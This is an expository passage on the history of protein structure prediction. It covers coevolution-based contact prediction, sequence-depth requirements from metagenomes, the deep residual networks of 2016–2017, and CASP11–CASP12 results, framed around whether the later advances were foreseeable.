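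Marks and colleagues reported errors of 2.7 to 4.8 Å, but only over the part of each protein that matched well, generally at least two thirds of it. Over the whole chain, only eight of the 15 top-ranked models reached a TM-score of 0.5, above which a model usually has the right fold. The best was Ras, a protein involved in cell growth, at 0.70. Rhodopsin, a light-sensing membrane protein and the largest in the set, scored 0.50. The method could therefore find the fold of a fairly large protein, though not reliably, and its best models were still rough. The test families were also large, with 2,000 to 72,000 sequences each.

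In 2012, Jones's group tested PSICOV on 150 families with large alignments. For 118 of them, at least half of the top L/5 long-range predictions were correct. The usual precision at CASP was then around 20%, but the two results are not comparable because CASP's free-modelling targets often had few known relatives.

Hetunandan Kamisetty and colleagues examined this weakness in 2013. They found that predictions made with pseudolikelihood were likely to be accurate if the number of distinct sequences was more than five times the protein's length. But biologists are also more likely to have solved a structure in a large family, and a modeller who can use that structure as a template may not need predicted contacts. Only 422 families in Pfam, the main catalogue of protein families, had enough sequences and differed enough from any known structure for the contacts to be useful.

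### Why so many sequences were needed

In the three-position example, the correlation of 0.25 between the two ends was exact, but a researcher has to estimate it from a limited sample. With 40 independent sequences, the typical error is about 0.15, so the estimate could easily be 0.40, which would look like a direct link. With 4,000 sequences, the error falls to about 0.015. The risk of false contacts is high because there are thousands of pairs of positions and few of them touch, so even an error that is rare for any one pair will occur in many pairs.

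A sequence adds information only if it differs enough from the others. A hundred nearly identical sequences from related bacteria provide little more information than one of them. Programs therefore give less weight to similar sequences, or group them into clusters and count the clusters.

Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data*, measured the requirement more precisely. They defined

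Nf = (number of sequence clusters at 80% identity) / √L

and took 27 large families with known structures. They removed sequences at random to simulate smaller families, predicted contacts from what was left, and built models with Rosetta, the Baker laboratory's modelling program. At an Nf of 64, the average model was about as accurate as one built from a template. Accuracy fell steadily as sequences became scarcer. The paper gives two figures for the lowest Nf at which models still had the right fold, 16 and 32.

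For a protein of 150 residues, an Nf of 64 means about 780 clusters, and the 2013 rule gives 750 distinct sequences. The two studies grouped sequences differently, so the close match is partly a coincidence, but a reader in 2017 had a reasonably consistent estimate of how much data the methods needed.

### The metagenome study of January 2017

Ovchinnikov and colleagues then counted the families that met the requirement. Pfam listed 14,849 families with at least 50 residues. Of these, 4,752 had a solved structure, and another 4,886 had a more distant relative that could serve as a template, though with less confidence in 902 cases. That left 5,211 families with no structural information. Only 392 of these, fewer than 8%, had an Nf of 64 or more in a standard sequence database.

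The researchers found more sequences in metagenomes, which biologists obtain by sequencing all the DNA in a sample of soil, seawater or other material without first growing the organisms in a laboratory. Most of the microbes had never been studied individually, and their genes brought some families as many as a hundred new sequences for each one they already had. The number of families with an Nf of at least 64 rose from 392 to 1,297, which was 25% of the families without structural information.

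Having enough sequences did not guarantee a usable model. The researchers set aside families with too few predicted contacts between distant parts of the chain, which left 921. They split these into 1,024 domains and ran Rosetta many times on each. If the best models from separate runs resembled one another, they took this as a sign that the predicted contacts had determined the shape. They ended up with models they trusted for 614 of the 5,211 families, about 12%. Of these, 206 were membrane proteins, which are hard to study by experiment, and 137 appeared to have folds not seen before.

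Three comparisons with experimental structures gave good reason to trust the models. The researchers tried the same procedure on 81 domains with recently solved structures. For 42 of them, the runs agreed with one another and with most of the predicted contacts. Of those 42 models, 25 had a TM-score above 0.7 and another 13 scored above 0.6. The group had also published models of 58 large families in 2015. Experimenters had since solved structures from six of those families, and all six models were close to the real structures. While the paper was in preparation, other researchers published structures for five of the 614 families, and the models for those five were also close.

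The 81-domain test also shows that the method was far from solving the problem. All 81 domains had an Nf of at least 64, but for nearly half, the runs did not converge on a satisfactory model. Only 25 (31%) had a model that met the convergence criterion and scored above 0.7.

The researchers wrote that the feasibility of such a result "was not at all apparent 5 years ago". Yet just over five years earlier, Marks and colleagues had published their 15 structures and concluded that the approach would apply to a rapidly increasing number of families. Some of those closest to the work could therefore see from the first tests where the method was heading, while others in the field remained unsure that it would work on a large scale.

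### What Söding and others expected next

Johannes Söding, a computational biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry, wrote a commentary, *Big-data approaches to protein structure prediction* (2017), for the same issue of *Science*. He noted that about half of known proteins had a relative of known structure that could serve as a template, and that no satisfactory solution had existed for the rest. He expected the rapid growth of metagenomic data to allow reliable predictions for many more families.

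Ovchinnikov and colleagues extrapolated from the growth of their own data and suggested that most families would have enough sequences "in several years". In *Unknown Protein Structures Predicted* (Williams 2017), the biochemist David Eisenberg, who was not involved in the study, said that computers could now produce very good models of protein structures.

A simple calculation supports the forecast. In 2014, *Improving Contact Prediction along Three Dimensions* reported more than 80 million known protein sequences, growing by over 50% a year. If every family gained distinct members at that rate, a family with an Nf of 16 would reach 64 in about three and a half years. With metagenomes included, 45% of the families without structural information already had an Nf of 16 or more, so close to half would have passed the threshold of 64 by about the end of the decade. Slightly faster growth would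 have made it a majority.

By the same calculation, a family with an Nf of 1 would take more than ten years to reach 64. The calculation's assumption is optimistic, because many new sequences closely resemble old ones and hardly raise Nf.

Predictions of this kind had been too optimistic before. Weigt and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the number of sequences should soon stop being a limit for most proteins widespread in bacteria. In 2017, a lack of sequences was still the main obstacle for most families without a known structure, although many of those families were not bacterial.

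### What database growth could and could not predict

Sequence databases kept growing, but not evenly. The main public databases held about 180 million sequences in late 2020, according to DeepMind's figure above. Growth of 50% a year from 80 million in 2014 would have produced about 900 million. Curators may have treated duplicates differently in the two counts, but the difference would have to be very large to explain the shortfall. Most of the growth was in metagenomic collections, which came to hold billions of sequences.

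It was harder to predict how many new structures those sequences would yield. Wang, Shi and colleagues searched 97 million genes from ocean samples in *Fueling ab initio folding with marine metagenomics enables structure and function predictions* (2019). Of 5,721 families without an experimental structure, 2,801 had at least one member in the ocean data, but they modelled only 27 and judged 20 of the models reliable. *How much metagenome data is needed for protein structure prediction* (2022) cites a later study that used 4.25 billion sequences from four environments to model 1,044 families. That is a large increase on 614, but only about a fifth of the families that lacked structural information in 2017.

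The 2022 review concludes that more sequences often do not lead to more structures, and that the choice of environment matters. For example, the ocean samples helped with 27 families that the 2017 study could not model from more than two billion sequences.

Database growth therefore gave reason to expect that computers would find the right fold for more families each year, but little reason to expect near-experimental accuracy. Even at an Nf of 64, the average model in the 2017 benchmark was only about as good as one built from a template, and no published curve suggested that more sequences would bring the same methods close to experimental accuracy.

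Growth in the sequence databases also did not have to raise scores at CASP, because free-modelling targets tend to come from smaller families. *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* (Buchan and Jones, 2017) reports that the median free-modelling target had 44 effective sequences in 2014 and 42 in 2016, even though the databases grew rapidly over those two years.

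Sequencing more microbes would not make coevolution methods work for every protein. Most metagenomic data came from bacteria and other organisms without a cell nucleus, so they helped little with families found only in animals, plants and fungi. Ovchinnikov and colleagues expected genome projects on fungi and other simple organisms to help with some of these. A family that exists in only a few species has few members to find, and a newly designed protein may have no natural relatives.

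Coevolution is also a property of a protein family, so it can't easily show how a single mutation changes one member's shape. After CASP13, AlQuraishi wrote that the growing number of sequences "virtually ensures" further improvement even without new methods, but that predicting any protein's structure from its own sequence alone would almost certainly require new ideas.

For the gradualist case, it matters whether the limit of about 780 clusters came from the alignments or the methods. There were already signs that methods could improve without more data. Weigt and colleagues had predicted contacts far better than mutual information could from the same 2,546 pairs, and pseudolikelihood had improved on matrix inversion. The Potts model also ignores some available information. It considers only two positions at a time, because even thousands of sequences are too few to estimate how often particular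 combinations of three amino acids occur. Researchers also fitted the model to each family separately and, apart from the prior information GREMLIN can add, did not use the tens of thousands of structures already solved for other proteins.

A program that had learned from those structures what real contact maps look like might need fewer sequences. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, write that deep learning depended less on the number of related sequences than direct coupling analysis did. The first strong evidence for this was just appearing in January 2017, from neural networks that took the couplings as input.

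## What deep residual networks added to contact prediction in 2016 and 2017

In 2016, at least three academic groups trained convolutional neural networks, which had transformed image recognition, to turn couplings into contact maps. They trained the networks on solved structures, which direct coupling analysis had not used. The most influential of these networks came from Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), which posted a preprint in September 2016 and published the final paper, *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2017), the following January. Anyone following the field could therefore study the method almost two years before the CASP13 results.

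### The contact map as an image

A contact map is like a black-and-white image with one pixel for each pair of residues. Predicting it resembles a standard image-recognition task, in which a network labels every pixel of a photograph as road, tree or sky. For each pair of residues, the network receives the strength of their coupling, calculated from the alignment, and any other numbers a researcher adds, in place of the red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph.

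Treating a contact map as an image is useful because neighbouring pixels carry information about one another. In a β-sheet, for example, stretches of chain called strands lie side by side. If two strands run in opposite directions and residue 20 touches residue 60, then 21 will usually touch 59, 22 will touch 58, and so on. These contacts form a diagonal line on the map. Golkov, Skwark and colleagues point out in *Protein contact prediction from amino acid co-evolution using convolutional networks* (2016) that two helices packed together produce a checkerboard pattern.

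Coupling methods do not use these patterns. Nothing in the Potts model favours contacts that could occur together in a real protein over contacts that could not.

Suppose two strands touch at the pairs 20–60, 21–59, 22–58, 23–57 and 24–56, with coupling scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Noise gives a score of 0.6 to the pair 35–80, which is not in contact and whose neighbours all score zero. Ranking the pairs by score puts the false contact 35–80 above the real contact 22–58. Averaging each score with those of its two neighbours along the diagonal raises the real contact to (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.57 and lowers the false one to (0 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.20.

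A convolutional network does many calculations of this kind. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the whole map and computes a weighted sum at every position. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches the contact maps of known structures, so nobody has to program the network to look for diagonals. Later layers apply new filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can detect larger arrangements, such as a sheet of several strands. As one would expect, *DESTINI*, which describes a similar network from 2019, reports that the predicted contacts were more coherent than raw couplings and included fewer isolated errors.

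### Earlier and rival networks

Contact predictors already used neural networks by 2012, and some of those networks were deep. Two deep networks from that year, CMAPpro and DNcon, did not use the fast methods for inferring couplings that were just becoming available. CMAPpro stopped improving at about ten layers, according to Wang and colleagues.

Wuyun, Zheng and colleagues, in *A large-scale comparative assessment of methods for residue–residue contact prediction* (2016), ran 15 programs on 680 proteins and measured long-range L/5 precision. Their results show how much the input mattered. Eight machine-learning programs, including DNcon, averaged 26%, and most of them did not use couplings. PSICOV, which uses couplings alone, reached 45%. MetaPSICOV, which feeds the output of three coupling programs and other information into a neural network, reached 66%.

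MetaPSICOV, from David Jones's group, had been the best contact predictor at CASP11. Its neural network has two stages. The first scores each pair of residues separately, and the second revises the result using neighbouring pairs. This uses some of the context in the map, but Jones's group trained the stages separately, so the first could not learn to adapt its output to the second. PconsC2, described in *Improved Contact Predictions Using the Recognition of Protein Like Contact Patterns* (2014), used the same idea with five layers but did not outperform MetaPSICOV at CASP11.

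Golkov and colleagues presented their network at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2016. It had only three layers, but it took as input all 441 (21 × 21) couplings for each pair of positions, which other programs reduced to a single score. It based each prediction on a window of 15 × 15 pairs.

Golkov and colleagues trained the network on 231 proteins from CASP9 and CASP10 and tested it on 89 from CASP11. Its long-range L/5 precision was 62%, compared with 52% for MetaPSICOV and 46% for the coupling program that supplied its input. One reviewer, in comments that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, objected that the experiment had used only about 300 structures when the databank held more than 100,000. Many of those structures are near-duplicates, so the usable number was much smaller. Still, the reviewer had identified training on more proteins as an obvious way to improve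 a method that already beat the winner of CASP11.

### How the residual network worked

Wang and colleagues used far more proteins and layers. Their system has two residual networks, one for single residues and one for pairs.

1. The first network receives 26 numbers for each residue. Twenty describe how often each amino acid appears at that position in related proteins. Three give the predicted chance that the residue lies in a helix, a strand or a loop, and three give the predicted degree to which water can reach it. Six layers then combine the numbers for each residue with those for its neighbours in the chain.
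2. The program converts these results into a table of pairs. For residues i and j, it joins the results for i, for j and for the residue halfway between them.
3. It adds information that exists only for pairs: the coupling from CCMpred, a fast program that fits a Potts model by pseudolikelihood, the mutual information, and a measure of how often the two types of amino acid touch in known structures.
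4. The second network applies about 60 convolutional layers to this table, using filters that cover 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pairs.
5. A final step turns the result for each pair into a probability of contact.

Both networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input:

X_new = X_old + f(X_old)

Here X_old is the table of numbers that enters the block, and f is the correction the block learns. Very deep ordinary networks are hard to train, partly because every layer has to preserve whatever later layers need. When no correction is useful, a residual block can learn an f close to zero, which leaves its input nearly unchanged. Computer-vision researchers introduced the design in December 2015, less than a year before Xu's group posted its preprint.

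Depth lets a network with small filters use distant parts of the contact map when it predicts each pair. Each 3 × 3 layer extends the reach of a prediction by one position in every direction, so 60 layers cover a window of 121 × 121 pairs. That is most of the map for a protein of 150 residues, whereas Golkov's network used a 15 × 15 window.

Training compares the predicted probability p_ij for each pair with the known answer c_ij, which is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

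loss = −(1/N) Σ w_ij [ c_ij ln p_ij + (1 − c_ij) ln(1 − p_ij) ]

where N is the number of pairs, plus a penalty on large weights in the network. A confident wrong answer makes the loss much larger than a hesitant one. The factor w_ij is there because fewer than 2% of pairs are contacts, so a network could achieve a fairly low loss by predicting no contacts at all. The researchers gave each contact extra weight, so that all contacts together counted for about an eighth as much as all the other pairs. If exactly 2% of pairs touch, each contact counts about six times as much as a pair that does not.

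The training set contained 6,767 proteins with known structures, no two of which shared more than 25% of their sequence. The researchers removed any protein that shared more than 25% of its sequence with a test protein or that a sensitive sequence search could link to one. They trained seven versions of the network on different samples of about 6,000 proteins and averaged the results.

### Precision on five test sets

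Wang and colleagues compared their network with CCMpred, which supplied the network's couplings, and with MetaPSICOV, which used similar inputs but a shallow network. Four of the five tests used structures that were already public. The fifth was a blind test on CAMEO, a weekly automated benchmark that sends servers the sequences of proteins whose structures are about to be released. The figures are long-range L/5 precision.

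| Test set | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 large protein families | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| 105 CASP11 targets | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| 76 hard CAMEO targets, 2015–2016 | 26% | 42% | 65% |
| 398 membrane proteins | 45% | 55% | 73% |
| 41 hard CAMEO targets, blind, autumn 2016 | 34% | 54% | 75% |

On the CASP11 targets, the residual network beat MetaPSICOV by 23 points, and MetaPSICOV beat CCMpred by 15. The network's lead over MetaPSICOV was almost as large in the blind test, so the researchers probably hadn't merely tuned it to proteins they had already seen. Its CASP11 score is not comparable with the 27% that won free modelling in 2014, because most of the 105 CASP11 targets were easier than free-modelling targets.

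The network also did better on the longer list of the top L contacts, getting 55% of them right on the CASP11 targets, compared with 35% for MetaPSICOV and 23% for CCMpred. This matters because a method can improve its L/5 precision without finding many more of the contacts that a modeller needs.

CCMpred's couplings were one of the network's inputs, so the improvement over CCMpred came from how the network used them and from what it had learned from other families. The network outperformed both competing methods at every alignment depth. Its lead was especially large for proteins with fewer than about 1,100 effective sequences, but it persisted above 8,000, where coupling methods had plenty of data. Coupling methods had therefore left a good deal of structural information in the alignments unused, as the gradualist case requires.

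The network still needed the couplings. Without CCMpred's output, precision on its top L/10 long-range contacts fell by about 15 points for ordinary water-soluble proteins, and by more for membrane proteins. Reducing the depth from 60 layers to 30 lowered precision by only about three points, while reducing it to nine lowered it by about 10. A forecaster could read these diminishing gains from depth as a warning.

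Wang and colleagues saw ways to improve the network. The memory of a single graphics processor limited them to fewer than 100 layers, so they planned to spread the work over several processors. More than 10,000 sufficiently different proteins were by then available for training. They also noted that the same network could predict the distance between two residues instead of just whether they were in contact, which would give a modeller more detailed information.

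### Folding proteins from the predicted contacts

Wang and colleagues tested whether the contacts were good enough to determine structures by giving the top 2L to CNS, a program that experimenters use to build models from measured distances. They required each predicted pair to lie between 3.5 and 8 Å apart and added predicted helices and strands. They did not simulate physical forces or borrow fragments from known structures, so the models depended mainly on the contacts.

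With the deep residual network's contacts, 203 of the 579 proteins in the CASP11, earlier CAMEO and membrane sets had at least one model out of five with a TM-score above 0.6, which makes a correct fold very likely. The number was 79 with MetaPSICOV's contacts and 62 with CCMpred's. The improvement was large, but almost two thirds of the proteins still had no model above 0.6.

One protein in the blind CAMEO test had 217 residues and only about 65 effective sequences. Most servers could use the known structure of a fruit-fly relative with 35% sequence identity as a template, but the two proteins fold differently. The residual network's model had a TM-score of 0.71, and no other server scored above 0.48, so the network had not simply copied the structure of a close relative.

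Membrane proteins, which sit in the fatty layer around a cell, provided broader evidence that the network had learned general patterns. Only about 100 of the training proteins were membrane proteins, yet 208 of the 398 tested had a model with a TM-score above 0.5, compared with 10 when the researchers used the training proteins as templates. Contact precision hardly changed when they removed all membrane proteins from the training set. The network seems to have learned how helices and strands pack together in any protein, which it could apply to folds absent from its training set.

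But even excellent contacts did not produce accurate models. For another blind CAMEO target, a 260-residue protein with a new fold, 96% of the network's top L/5 long-range contacts were correct, as were 71% of its top L. The model built from these contacts still had an average error of about 7 Å and a TM-score of 0.61. This was an impressive result for 2016, since no other server got the fold right, but it was very far from experimental accuracy, where errors are closer to 1 Å. To a forecaster, this suggested that better contacts alone might give the correct fold for many more proteins without getting the details right.

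### The blind test at CASP12 and the later figure

Xu's group entered an unfinished version of its network, called RaptorX-Contact, in CASP12 between May and July 2016. Its long-range L/5 precision was 47% on 38 free-modelling domains with a median of about 58 effective sequences, the best result of the contest by a small margin. Buchan and Jones report that MetaPSICOV2, an update of MetaPSICOV with two hidden layers in its main network, reached 43% on a slightly different set of 35 domains. TTIC's *CASP12 RRRanking*, a table by Xu's group that also counts medium-range contacts, lists the two programs at 56% and 51%.

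DeepContact, another convolutional network, had nine layers and no residual blocks but did about as well as RaptorX-Contact. *Enhancing Evolutionary Couplings with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Palmedo and colleagues, 2018) compares the two on the 37 free-modelling targets for which both had submitted predictions, using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of contacts found. RaptorX-Contact scored slightly higher on medium- and long-range contacts together (20.7 to 20.0), and DeepContact scored higher on long-range contacts alone (20.8 to 20.2). The contest therefore showed that convolutional networks worked, but not that very deep ones worked better.

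A later report from Xu's group suggested more progress than the CASP12 rankings, which on their own could reasonably have looked like another modest improvement. The group ran a more complete version of RaptorX-Contact on the same 38 domains, and precision rose from 47% to 59%. This test was not blind, because the structures were public by then, and part of the gain may reflect tuning to these targets.

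There were still good reasons to believe most of the gain. In the blind CAMEO test, which began only weeks after CASP12 closed, the network led the original MetaPSICOV by 21 points, closer to the later figure than to the narrow win at CASP12. Xu's group also ran the method as a public web server, so sceptics could submit a protein whose structure was about to be released and check the prediction. *DeepConPred2* (2018), which describes a rival program, tested RaptorX-Contact just before CASP13 on 22 of the free-modelling targets from CASP12 and found a precision of 58.6%. The other three programs in the comparison scored between 53% and 63%. By then, several groups had well exceeded the best result of 2016.

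The 59% figure was an early indicator of results at the next blind contest, CASP13. If the new targets were about as hard as the old ones, an existing method should score close to 60%, and rivals had two years to copy or improve it. The best precision at CASP13 was just over 70%, so about half of the increase from 47% had already appeared in Xu's results on the old targets.

The effect on structures was less certain. Liu and colleagues folded 36 free-modelling targets from CASP12 with DeepContact's predictions and a standard modelling program. The models were better than those from CCMpred's contacts in every case, but only four had a TM-score above 0.5. Liu and colleagues still suggested that the field was "near a paradigm shift" in modelling proteins without templates. Their paper appeared in January 2018, before anyone outside DeepMind knew how AlphaFold 1 would perform, so the suggestion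 counts as a forecast. They predicted the direction of progress and implied that a large change was close, but gave no date or level of accuracy.

### Was this the field's ImageNet moment?

In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi compares Xu's paper with the 2012 ImageNet result. The comparison depends on two claims we can check: that the paper was the first in its field to show deep learning outperforming conventional methods, and that the field then took notice.

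The second claim is well supported. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues, 2019) reports that deep neural networks dominated contact prediction at CASP13, where the winning precision from CASP12 would not have placed in the top third. A 2024 review, *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, also calls RaptorX-Contact a breakthrough, although both the review and AlQuraishi's assessment of the paper were written with knowledge of what followed.

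The claim that Xu's network was first is weaker, because Golkov's network and DeepContact came out of the same period and both beat MetaPSICOV in their own tests. Xu's network, RaptorX-Contact, also won its first contest, CASP12, by a much smaller margin than the winning network on ImageNet had in 2012. The ImageNet winner left the right label out of its top five guesses for about 15% of images, compared with about 26% for the next-best entry. RaptorX-Contact led by about four points, over a rival that was itself a neural network. RaptorX-Contact also came too late to affect the structures that groups submitted at CASP12, and the group with the best structures made little use of deep learning, as AlQuraishi wrote in 2019.

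AlQuraishi's label therefore fits the work of 2016 as a whole better than it fits a single paper. That strengthens the gradualist case for foreseeability. If three groups reached similar methods at about the same time, the advance depended less on one team's insight than on tools and data available to everyone.

A forecaster who knew the history of image recognition could have concluded in 2017 that other groups would adopt deep networks quickly, and that accuracy would keep rising for several years as researchers refined the networks and trained them on more data. The forecaster could also have concluded that large technology companies might enter the field, since Google and Microsoft had built the winning ImageNet networks of 2014 and 2015.

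We can also make a rough forecast from the ImageNet record, where the best error rate fell from about 15% in 2012 to 7% in 2014 and below 4% in 2015. If contact prediction had improved at a similar rate from 2016, RaptorX-Contact's 53% error at CASP12 would have fallen to about 23% in 2018 and 12% in 2019. That implies a precision of 77% at CASP13 and at least 88% by CASP14. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports a best precision of 74% at CASP13, slightly above the assessors' figure, and 75% at CASP14. The forecast would have been close for 2018 but much too high for 2020.

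Researchers in 2017 had reasons to expect the analogy to fail in this way. The ImageNet networks learned from more than a million labelled images, whereas biologists had solved the structures of only about 10,000 sufficiently different proteins and could add new ones only slowly. Xu's group had also started with the residual design that won ImageNet in 2015, so contact prediction already incorporated three years of progress in computer vision, which left fewer easy improvements to adopt.

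The analogy is also of little use for predicting the accuracy of finished protein models. Contact prediction is only one step in building a protein structure, whereas labeling a photograph correctly is the whole task that ImageNet measures. To forecast GDT_TS from contact precision, someone in 2017 would also have needed to know how much a given improvement in contacts raised model quality.

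## Whether better contacts produced better structures at CASP11 and CASP12

CASP11 and CASP12 were the first blind contests in which coevolution clearly improved contact prediction, so they were the first real test of whether better contacts led to better protein models. On average they did, but the link was much weaker on individual targets. A forecaster could have found reasons for both optimism and doubt in these results.

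### CASP11: a small average gain and one large protein

The best long-range L/5 precision in free modelling rose from 21% at CASP10 to 27% at CASP11. Schaarschmidt and colleagues, who assessed contact prediction at CASP12, report that only one method, David Jones's MetaPSICOV, clearly beat the best CASP10 result.

Most targets had too few related sequences for the new methods. Kosciolek and Jones (2016) write in *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* that coevolution had been applicable to only a handful of CASP targets. The Baker group's report on CASP11, *Improved de novo Structure Prediction in CASP11 by Incorporating Co-evolution Information* (Ovchinnikov, Kim and colleagues, 2015), found that half of the free-modelling targets had fewer related sequences than residues.

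The Baker group's automatic server, Robetta, used predicted contacts on 13 of the 45 free-modelling domains. After the contest, the group reran the server on those 13 without the contacts. The contacts had raised GDT_TS on nine domains, and by more than 6 points on five. The benefit was modest, and most of the server's free-modelling models were still poor.

The group also worked by hand on four targets with predicted contacts. The figures are GDT_TS.

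| Target | Sequences per residue | Baker group | Its server | Best other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0806 | 4.6 | 60.7 | 26.2 | 34.7 |
| T0824 | 2.5 | 55.3 | 28.5 | 41.2 |
| T0826-D1 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 23.4 | 37.7 |
| T0836 | 1.1 | 39.0 | 27.0 | 44.1 |

T0806, the highlight of the contest, has 256 residues and a complicated fold, and no protein of known structure resembled it in sequence. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* (Ovchinnikov, Kinch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the model of T0806 had an average error of 3.6 Å over the whole chain and 2.9 Å over 223 residues. In 20 years of CASP, nobody had come close to this accuracy for a protein of more than 100 residues without a template.

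The prediction worked partly because T0806 belongs to a large family, which made its contacts reliable. It also mattered how Rosetta, the group's modelling program, used them. Rosetta adds a penalty for each predicted contact that a model fails to make:

penalty(d) = 3w / (1 + exp[−s(d − c)])

Here d is the distance between the two residues in the model, and w is larger for stronger couplings. The cutoff c and the slope s depend on the two amino acids. With a cutoff of 8 Å and a slope of 1, the penalty is 0.36w at 6 Å, 2.95w at 12 Å and 3w at 30 Å. Because the penalty hardly grows beyond 12 Å, Rosetta can leave a false contact unsatisfied when it conflicts with the others, instead of distorting the whole model to fit it.

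The formula barely pulls distant residues together, so the program has to try a great many arrangements to find the right one. Robetta built about 71,000 models per target on volunteers' computers. For T0806, the group then repeatedly recombined the best parts of different models. Much of the improvement came from this step, since the server's model, built without it, had an error of 11.6 Å. Rosetta runs without predicted contacts did not converge on any structure. With more computing time after the contest, the error fell to 2.1 Å over 245 residues.

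The group's other success, its model of T0824, still had large errors. *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* reports that the model had the right number of strands and helices in roughly the right places, but that parts of the backbone were off by as much as 6.5 Å, especially near the residues that the enzyme needs to cut DNA.

### Contact precision at CASP12

Two years later, Schaarschmidt and colleagues compared 32 distinct methods on 38 free-modelling domains. The best reached an average long-range L/5 precision of 47%. Twelve methods exceeded 40%, 26 beat the best result of 2014, and the top ten did not differ significantly. The advance was much broader than in 2014, when one group was far ahead of the rest.

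The assessors found that average precision on a target rose with the logarithm of its alignment depth, which accounted for a little over half of the variation between targets (R² of about 0.56). Protein length accounted for almost none (R² of about 0.03). Contacts were therefore no harder to predict in large proteins than in small ones, whereas before coevolution methods, large proteins had been nearly impossible to model without a template.

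The share of predicted contacts that were right varied widely between targets, so the 47% average doesn't describe a typical one. Buchan and Jones's table of results shows that MetaPSICOV2, which came second, scored at least 80% on eight of its 35 domains and below 20% on 13. A modeller therefore had plenty of good contacts for some proteins and almost none for others.

Buchan and Jones also doubted that the methods had improved as much as the average scores had. They ran their 2014 program on the CASP12 targets that had not needed the special handling of separate domains in the new version, MetaPSICOV2. The old program scored 43.6% and the new one 45.5%. They attributed at most about 5 points of MetaPSICOV's rise since CASP11 to their own changes, and about 13 to the choice of targets and the growth of sequence databases. Six of the CASP12 domains had more than 500 effective sequences, compared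 with one at CASP11. Without those six, MetaPSICOV2's average falls from 43% to 35%.

This does not necessarily contradict the CASP organisers' finding that the hardest category was about equally difficult at both contests. They measure difficulty by how closely a target resembles known structures, which ignores how many related sequences it has. Two sets of targets can therefore be equally hard by this measure but differ greatly in difficulty for a coevolution method.

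### Free models at CASP12

The models improved along with the contacts between CASP11 and CASP12. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XII* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' overview of CASP12, reports 32 free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues. Half of them had at least one model with a GDT_TS above 50, roughly the level at which the fold is right. At CASP11, the new contact methods had produced accurate models of only two relatively large proteins. The organisers credit the contacts, because the good models were mostly for targets with deep alignments. By the same reasoning, some of the improvement must also have come from CASP12 having more such targets.

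In *Assessment of hard target modeling in CASP12*, Abriata, Tamò and colleagues (2018) judged the free-modelling and borderline targets using GDT_TS and five other measures. The organisers called the improvement dramatic, but the paper's full title refers more cautiously to the "emerging role" of alignment-based contact prediction.

Individual groups' results also looked less impressive than the best models from all groups combined. Zhang, Mortuza and colleagues report in *Template-based and free modeling of I-TASSER and QUARK pipelines* that Yang Zhang's main server found the right fold (TM-score above 0.5) for 11 of 39 free-modelling targets.

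Zhang's group also measured the contacts' contribution by running its template-free program, QUARK, without them on 47 hard targets after the contest and comparing the results with those it had submitted. Contacts raised the average TM-score of the best of five models from 0.30 to 0.41 and corrected the fold of seven targets, but most of the 47 still had the wrong fold.

### The assessors' Rosetta experiment

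Groups at CASP differ in their modelling programs as well as their contacts, so the contest results alone don't isolate the effect of better contacts. Schaarschmidt and colleagues therefore ran every group's contacts through the same standard version of Rosetta for the 14 single-domain free-modelling targets.

For each target and each of the 32 methods, Rosetta built 1,000 models from each of several contact lists, ranging in length from the top L/5 contacts to the top 3L. It also built models without contacts for comparison. The experiment produced about 2.6 million models in total.

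Contacts helped most with choosing between models. Among all the models, the highest GDT_TS was 63 without contacts and 70 with them. Among the five models per target that Rosetta rated best, it was 45 without contacts and still 70 with them. Rosetta could sometimes build a fairly good model by chance, but it needed the contacts to pick that model out. This matters because a group at CASP can submit only five models.

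More precise contacts led to better models for most targets, but the strength of the effect varied:

- T0915, a bundle of eight helices: the best model improved from 35 to 52. Without contacts, Rosetta had put three of the helices in the wrong place.
- T0904: every list with a precision above 60% improved the best model.
- T0941: contacts hardly helped at all. This target had only about three effective sequences by Buchan and Jones's count, so its contacts were poor.
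- T0866: several lists with a precision close to 100% brought a moderate improvement or none.

The assessors left seven of the 14 targets out of part of the analysis because their models were so poor. On the other seven, some groups' contacts improved the models for six targets, while other groups' contacts improved only one. iFold_1 and Deepfold-Contact ranked among the highest for contact precision, but their contacts made the models worse in most cases. One of the two most helpful methods ranked only tenth for precision. It took its contacts from predicted structures, which may have helped because contacts from a single three-dimensional model can all occur together.

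### Why T0866 did not improve

At CASP10, the organisers gave predictors some of the real contacts in certain targets. Kim, DiMaio and colleagues (2014), in *One contact for every twelve residues*, concluded from the Baker group's results that just one correct contact per 12 residues is enough to get the overall fold right.

By this rule, a protein of 150 residues would need about 13 correct contacts. Its L/5 list has 30 pairs. At the best method's average precision, about eight of these would have been correct in CASP11 and 14 in CASP12. For the average free-modelling target, the best method would therefore have had too few correct contacts in CASP11 and enough in CASP12.

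But the contacts at CASP10 were all correct, whereas this example has 16 false contacts alongside the 14 correct ones. The calculation, like the average precision, also doesn't show that some targets had excellent contacts and others had almost none.

The small improvement in the models of T0866 is harder to explain. The domain has about 104 residues, so nine correct contacts should have been enough, and some methods supplied about 49 correct contacts out of 52. A lack of correct contacts therefore can't be the reason.

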